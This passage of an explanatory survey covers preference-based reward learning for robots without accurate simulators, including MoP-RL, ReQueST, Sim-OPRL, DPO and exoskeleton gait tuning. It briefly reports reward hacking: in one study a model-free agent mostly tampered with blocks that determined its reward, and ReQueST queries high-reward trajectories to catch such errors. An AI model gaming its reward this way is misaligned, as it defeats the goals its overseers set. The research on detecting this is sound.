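| Maze, coordinates: PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates: MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates: MoP-RL with 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 1,018 | 100% success |
| Maze, images: PEBBLE | 2,000 | 3,300 | 5,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, images: PEBBLE, longer exploration | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
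| Maze, images: MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
| Maze, images: MoP-RL with 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 69% success |
| Itch scratching: PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | −46.1 average reward |
| Itch scratching: MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | −26.9 average reward |

The MoP-RL abstract claims "significantly fewer environment interactions", which is true of the training rollouts. In the maze with coordinates, MoP-RL needed 30 training rollouts and PEBBLE needed 200. Counting the initial rollouts, MoP-RL used about three times as much data as PEBBLE to learn one person's preferences.

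The comparison changes if many people use the same robot, because the dynamics don't depend on who is answering. Liu and colleagues make this argument themselves. PEBBLE's exploration doesn't depend on the person either, so suppose that both methods reuse their initial stage. For n users, the totals are

MoP-RL: 1,000 + 30n

PEBBLE: 150 + 200n

MoP-RL and PEBBLE both need 1,150 rollouts for five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer from the sixth user onwards. If PEBBLE had to explore again for each user, MoP-RL would need fewer from the fourth. But PEBBLE can also recalculate the reward of old experience, so a second user might benefit from the first user's training rollouts. That would raise the number of users at which the two methods are equal, though nobody has tested by how much.

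On itch scratching, the same calculation favours MoP-RL only from the 26th user. The comparison isn't quite fair because MoP-RL also earned a better reward, though the averages cover just four runs each. The clearest success is the maze with images, where MoP-RL used less data in total and was the only method to reach the goal. But PEBBLE wasn't designed for images, so Liu's team had to adapt it.

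In a fourth task, MoP-RL taught a simulated hopping robot to backflip after 5,000 initial rollouts. This result is a single example, with no comparison against PEBBLE. All four tasks were simulated, and the synthetic labeller made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method works with an inconsistent person or a real robot's sensors.

MoP-RL also leaves a safety problem in its first stage. Showing a person imagined motions is safe, but a real robot would first have to make 1,000 runs of random movement or seek out unfamiliar states. A team could do this stage once under close supervision, perhaps with soft obstacles and nobody nearby, which is easier than supervising every user's training. MoP-RL therefore suits a fleet of identical robots with many users better than a single robot with one owner.

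### Learning about danger from imagined motions

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, an earlier method that puts more emphasis on safety. It also fits a model to recorded motion and shows people what the model predicts. They label each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, rather than comparing two trajectories. Labeling takes more effort per trajectory but gives the program more information. Reddy and colleagues note that the method could use comparisons instead.

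ReQueST composes each imagined trajectory τ by solving

maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The second term measures how plausible the trajectory is under the learned model. J stands for one of four goals: finding trajectories on which several reward networks disagree, trajectories with a very high predicted reward, trajectories with a very low one, or trajectories unlike any the person has labelled. The high-reward trajectories help catch reward hacking. If driving across a flower bed gets a very high predicted reward, the person can correct the error before any robot does it.

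The setting λ determines how realistic the questions have to be, and the best value differed between tasks. ReQueST did best in a car-racing game when every question followed the learned dynamics exactly, but in a simple navigation task it did best with λ = 0, when the program could place the agent anywhere without computing how it got there. The navigation result agrees with the earlier argument that a person can usefully judge a motion the robot could never make, but it is weak evidence because the researchers set up the task so that realistic questions would fail.

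In that task, the agent practised in one corner and never encountered a trap in the opposite corner. When it later started near the trap, methods that had queried users only about visited states failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap. Simulated users gave all the answers. The recordings came from random movement, so ReQueST avoids unsafe states while learning the reward but not necessarily while learning the dynamics.

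In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced random movement with careful exploration by people. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors recorded 15,000 trajectories, and a network learned to predict the video frame by frame. One contractor at a time then watched predicted clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was.

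Learning the dynamics took 160 hours of human work and learning the reward took 10, so 94 per cent of the effort went into replacing the simulator. If the same video model were used for ten tasks of similar difficulty, the average work per task would fall from 170 hours to 26. Extra effort would have been better spent on the dynamics, because more recordings kept improving the video model, while the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 curves.

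The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. A model-free agent trained on the true reward collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer accidents, counting the contractors' falls during recording. In a second version of the task, the agent could tamper with blocks that determined its reward. The model-free agent mostly tampered with the blocks, while the ReQueST agent learned to collect apples.

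Rahtz and colleagues left real robots to future work and gave good reasons why they would be harder. Human exploration works only if people can explore safely, and few people can do that in a task like flying a helicopter upside down. The method also relies partly on states that are close to dangerous but not yet dangerous. Such states are rare when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Recording the robot with plastic cups might help.

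They also expected better image generation to make harder tasks possible. Sharper video would help people see what is happening, but it can still show the wrong motion, so a learned video model's predictions need to be tested like those of any other dynamics model.

Researchers who have a simulator tend to use it. When *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) compared its method with ReQueST, it replaced ReQueST's learned model with the physics simulator. This made the comparison fairer but removed the part of ReQueST that would matter most to a team without a simulator.

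### Working from recordings alone

Some teams have thousands of recorded motions but can't let a half-trained policy control the robot. They can use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from the recordings alone. This normally requires a reward for every recorded step, but a program can learn the reward from preference comparisons.

The simplest approach is to ask people to compare pairs of recorded trajectories. Shin and colleagues developed this as OPRL (offline preference-based reward learning). *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions, one that picks pairs at random and one that picks pairs for which the predicted answer is most uncertain. Since the robot actually made these motions, model errors can't distort what people see. But if the recordings contain only clumsy driving, people can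 only say which clumsy drive they prefer.

Pace's team proposed Sim-OPRL, which fits several dynamics networks to the recordings and uses them to generate new trajectories for people to compare. It trains one candidate policy for each of several reward networks, runs the candidates in the learned model, and shows people the pair of trajectories whose ranking is most uncertain. People therefore compare behaviour that might turn out to be best.

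The program is deliberately cautious about the dynamics. When it trains the final policy, it scores each step as

r̂ − λ_R u_R − λ_T u_T

where r̂ is the estimated reward, u_R measures how much the reward networks disagree, and u_T measures how much the dynamics networks disagree. The two λ values set the strength of the penalties. Suppose a delivery robot has only ever driven at up to 1.5 m/s. A plan to drive at 2.5 m/s has a predicted reward of 10, but the networks disagree about where the robot will stop, which costs 4 points. A plan to drive at 1.4 m/s has a predicted reward of 8 and a penalty of 0.5. The program chooses the slower plan, at 7.5 points against 6. MoP-RL, by contrast, would have added a bonus for the unfamiliar speed.

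### How much the recordings have to cover

Pace and colleagues proved a limit on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. With logarithmic factors folded into the constants c₁ and c₂, the limit for OPRL is

shortfall ≤ H R_max C_T √(c₁/N_o) + 2 α κ C_R √(c₂/N_p)

The first term comes from not knowing the dynamics, and the second comes from not knowing the reward. H is the number of steps in a trajectory, R_max is the largest possible total reward, N_o is the number of recorded steps, and N_p is the number of answers. κ depends on how sharply preferences respond to differences in reward, and α is at most 1 and is smaller when the questions are better chosen. C_T and C_R measure how poorly the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour.

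C_T is at most the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the recordings do. Suppose the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time in narrow doorways, and the recordings spend 1 per cent there. If no other ratio is larger, C_T is at most 20. To guarantee the same result as a perfectly matched set of recordings, the team might need 400 times as many steps, because the error shrinks only with the square root of N_o. If the recordings never include something the best policy must do, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on the error.

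For Sim-OPRL, the second term loses both α and C_R, because the program can generate the trajectories it wants to ask about. The first term stays the same, so no number of answers can make up for missing dynamics data. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²

where ε is the shortfall the team will accept and ε_T is the part caused by the dynamics. If the team accepts 20 points and the dynamics account for 10, the remaining allowance is 10. If the dynamics account for 15, the allowance is 5 and the program needs four times as many answers.

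The experiments followed the same pattern. The table shows the average number of answers each method needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The online method could also try motions in the true environment.

| Simulated task | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid of squares | 66 | 49 | 32 |
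| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated cheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treatment of sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed fewer answers than OPRL on every task, though only about 30 per cent fewer on the cheetah, the one robot-like task. Access to the true environment reduced the number further. Both offline methods did best with recordings of nearly optimal behaviour. Recordings of optimal behaviour were less useful because they were so alike that comparing them revealed little about the reward.

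Sim-OPRL suits a team with varied recordings of competent behaviour, such as logs of people driving the delivery robot. If those logs include several styles that people might want, Shin's OPRL is simpler and doesn't show people imagined motions. Liu and colleagues point out that OPRL needs many recordings, so it won't help much with a newly built robot.

### Starting from earlier tasks

Data from other tasks can also reduce the number of questions. Suppose a car has already learned the preferences of 30 passengers, and all their weights on a short stop lie between 0.5 and 0.7. For the next passenger, the program can start with that range instead of 0 to 1. The range is a fifth as wide, which saves about 2.3 error-free answers. Narrowing six weights by the same amount saves about 14.

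Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot preference learning (2022) applies this idea to neural networks. It trains a reward network on comparisons from earlier tasks so that the network can adapt to a new task with only a few more. This assumes that the new task resembles the earlier ones. A robot that has learned to open drawers and cupboards might quickly learn how somebody wants it to open a window, but it would have no such advantage in folding a towel.

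Few-shot learning doesn't replace the model of the robot. Even if a reward network adapts after 20 answers, the policy it trains still needs an environment to train in. Few-shot learning is therefore most useful alongside a simulator, a learned model or a policy that can already do most of the task.

A large robot policy that has learned from many demonstrations is an example of such a policy. A program can train it directly on comparisons with direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training that needs neither a separate reward network nor a planner. The loss for a pair in which the person prefers A is

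loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to all the actions in A, π₀(A) is the same probability before the new training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly changes in the policy affect the predicted preference. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of A's actions and halves that of B's, the predicted chance that the person prefers A rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

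The robot's dynamics don't appear in this formula. The probability of a trajectory also includes the probability of each next state, but that is the same under the old and new policies, so it cancels. A team can therefore compute the loss from recordings alone.

Computing the loss without a model doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the changed policy may bring the robot into states that the comparisons don't cover. For example, a delivery robot that learns to pass people at a greater distance may end up close to walls that it used to avoid. The method suits small changes to a policy that already works, and the team may need to record and compare new motions after each round of training.

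### Letting people judge the real robot

With a real robot, the person sees and feels exactly the motion that the program is learning about, and the best setting found does not need to be transferred from simulation. But each candidate takes time to test and has to be safe.

In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) kept the number of candidates down by giving a KUKA arm a hand-designed controller with seven adjustable numbers for handing over a bottle. Four set how stiffly the arm resisted pushing and twisting, two set the distances at which it started and stopped tracking the person's hand by camera, and one set how readily the fingers opened. The robot also measured how fast the hand approached, so it could use different settings for someone walking past.

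After each handover, the person either rated it from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than the previous one. People mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad. A Gaussian process combined both kinds of feedback to predict the reward for many untried settings, and the program used those predictions to improve the controller.

The robot performed 40 handovers before the first update and 10 more before each later one. Averaged over five separate learning runs, the estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8. The gain was modest, partly because the starting controller was already reasonable. The reward was estimated from the same feedback that guided the learning, so a blind comparison between the first and last controllers would have been more convincing.

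The learned settings make physical sense. The arm's resistance to twisting fell by about half, so the bottle turned more easily with the person's hand. When the hand moved fast, the arm also became much less stiff in the direction that supported the bottle's weight, which reduced the force on the person. When the receiver stood still, people liked handovers that took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and disliked ones in which the robot held on for a second or two.

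The experiment involved one bottle and what the researchers call "a small number of people". The arm's controller still relied on a model of the robot, using its inertia and cancelling gravity, but nobody had to model the person, including how they would grip the bottle and what would feel comfortable. The researchers chose the starting settings so that the robot wouldn't drop the bottle, which made it reasonably safe to experiment.

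Later work on handovers relied more on recordings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people and added preference learning. In user studies, handovers were faster and more comfortable when the robot adjusted to a moving receiver than when it assumed the receiver was standing still. These results don't show how much preference learning contributed.

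### Exoskeletons and other machines that people wear

Comfort matters even more when a person wears the robot. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs with 12 motorised joints. After each short walk, the wearer said whether it felt better or worse than the last one, and could also suggest a change, such as a longer step. Because each walk was compared with the previous one, each answer required only one new walk instead of the two needed to compare a new pair.

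In one experiment, three people each tried 20 gaits that differed in step length. The program selected a similar but distinct step length for each person, and each then ranked three of the gaits without knowing which was which. The experiment shows that the procedure is practical, but three people and one adjustable number are too few to learn much about how much people differ.

Engineers had calculated a library of these exoskeleton gaits before the wearer tried them, using equations of motion that included the impact of each footstep. The model had to be accurate enough for every gait in the library to be stable on the machine, but it didn't have to predict comfort, because the team could ask the wearer about that.

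A year later, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) increased the number of adjustable quantities to six, including step width, step duration and the tilt of the pelvis. With ten settings for each, there are a million possible gaits, too many for the 2019 program to keep track of. The new program searches one line at a time, drawing each in a random direction through the best gait so far. It considers only the points on that line and the gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. With ten points per line, it considers at most 48 gaits on the twentieth round.

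In simulations with made-up preferences, the program found good settings in about 20 rounds when the wearer could also suggest changes. In a later test with six able-bodied people, most of their preferences matched measures of how stable the gait was in motion, but one person's matched measures of stability when standing still. This is better evidence of individual differences than the three-person study gave. The results may not apply to people who can't walk unaided, for whom the company Wandercraft developed the exoskeleton.

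### Why a few numbers are affordable

These studies adjusted so few numbers because each answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information. Picking one of ten settings takes at least 3.3 bits, so six quantities with ten settings each take about 20 bits, or at least 20 error-free answers. If each walk lasts two minutes, that is 40 minutes of walking. A neural network with 5,000 weights and ten settings per weight would take more than 16,000 answers. That figure is too high, because many combinations of weights produce the same motion, but no wearer could give close to 16,000 answers.

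Real answers also contain mistakes, and the search can fail even with only four numbers to adjust. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes a person who tried to find the most comfortable settings for a motorised artificial foot. The person walked with each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the previous one. Each round had 11 of these trials, covering five settings. At the end, the person tried the optimised settings, a generic controller and the settings the search had started from, and liked the starting settings best.

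This result comes from one person, so it doesn't show that preference tuning usually fails. The trials may have been too short for the person to get used to each setting, or the differences between settings too small to feel. Including the starting controller in the final test was still useful, because without it the team could easily have mistaken the last setting for an improvement.

Researchers are still developing the approach for devices that assist walking. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, use the wearer's preferences to guide the tuning. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) discusses training a preference model on data from other people, but favors learning only from the current wearer because collecting the other data is expensive.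 That choice makes sense when there are only a few parameters to adjust, but data from other wearers could be worth collecting when there are more.

### Choosing an approach and checking it

| Approach | When it suits | What replaces the accurate model | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | Many users or tasks on the same robot | Recordings that cover the motions the planner will try | Predict held-out recordings over the whole planning horizon |
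| Existing recordings | Varied, competent behaviour is on file and practice is unsafe | Recordings that cover the best policy | Look for disagreement between dynamics networks along the planned path |
| Earlier tasks | The new task closely resembles old ones | Similarity between the tasks | Predict the first answers before learning from them |
| The real robot | A few numbers describe the behaviour and each trial is short and safe | A small search space | Compare the result blind with the starting setting |

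The first check should cover the whole horizon because small errors at each step can build up.

A team can check whether a reward network trained on earlier tasks is relevant to a new one by asking only a few questions. If the network correctly predicts nine or ten of the first ten answers, it has probably learned something relevant, since guessing would do that well only about once in a hundred tries. If it gets five right, starting again with an untrained network is probably better.

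A team can also combine methods. For the delivery robot, the team could learn the preferred stopping distance and speed from a few dozen real approaches, because those are only two numbers. It could then use recorded drives to learn how the robot should behave in a crowd, where there are too many possible situations to try each one.
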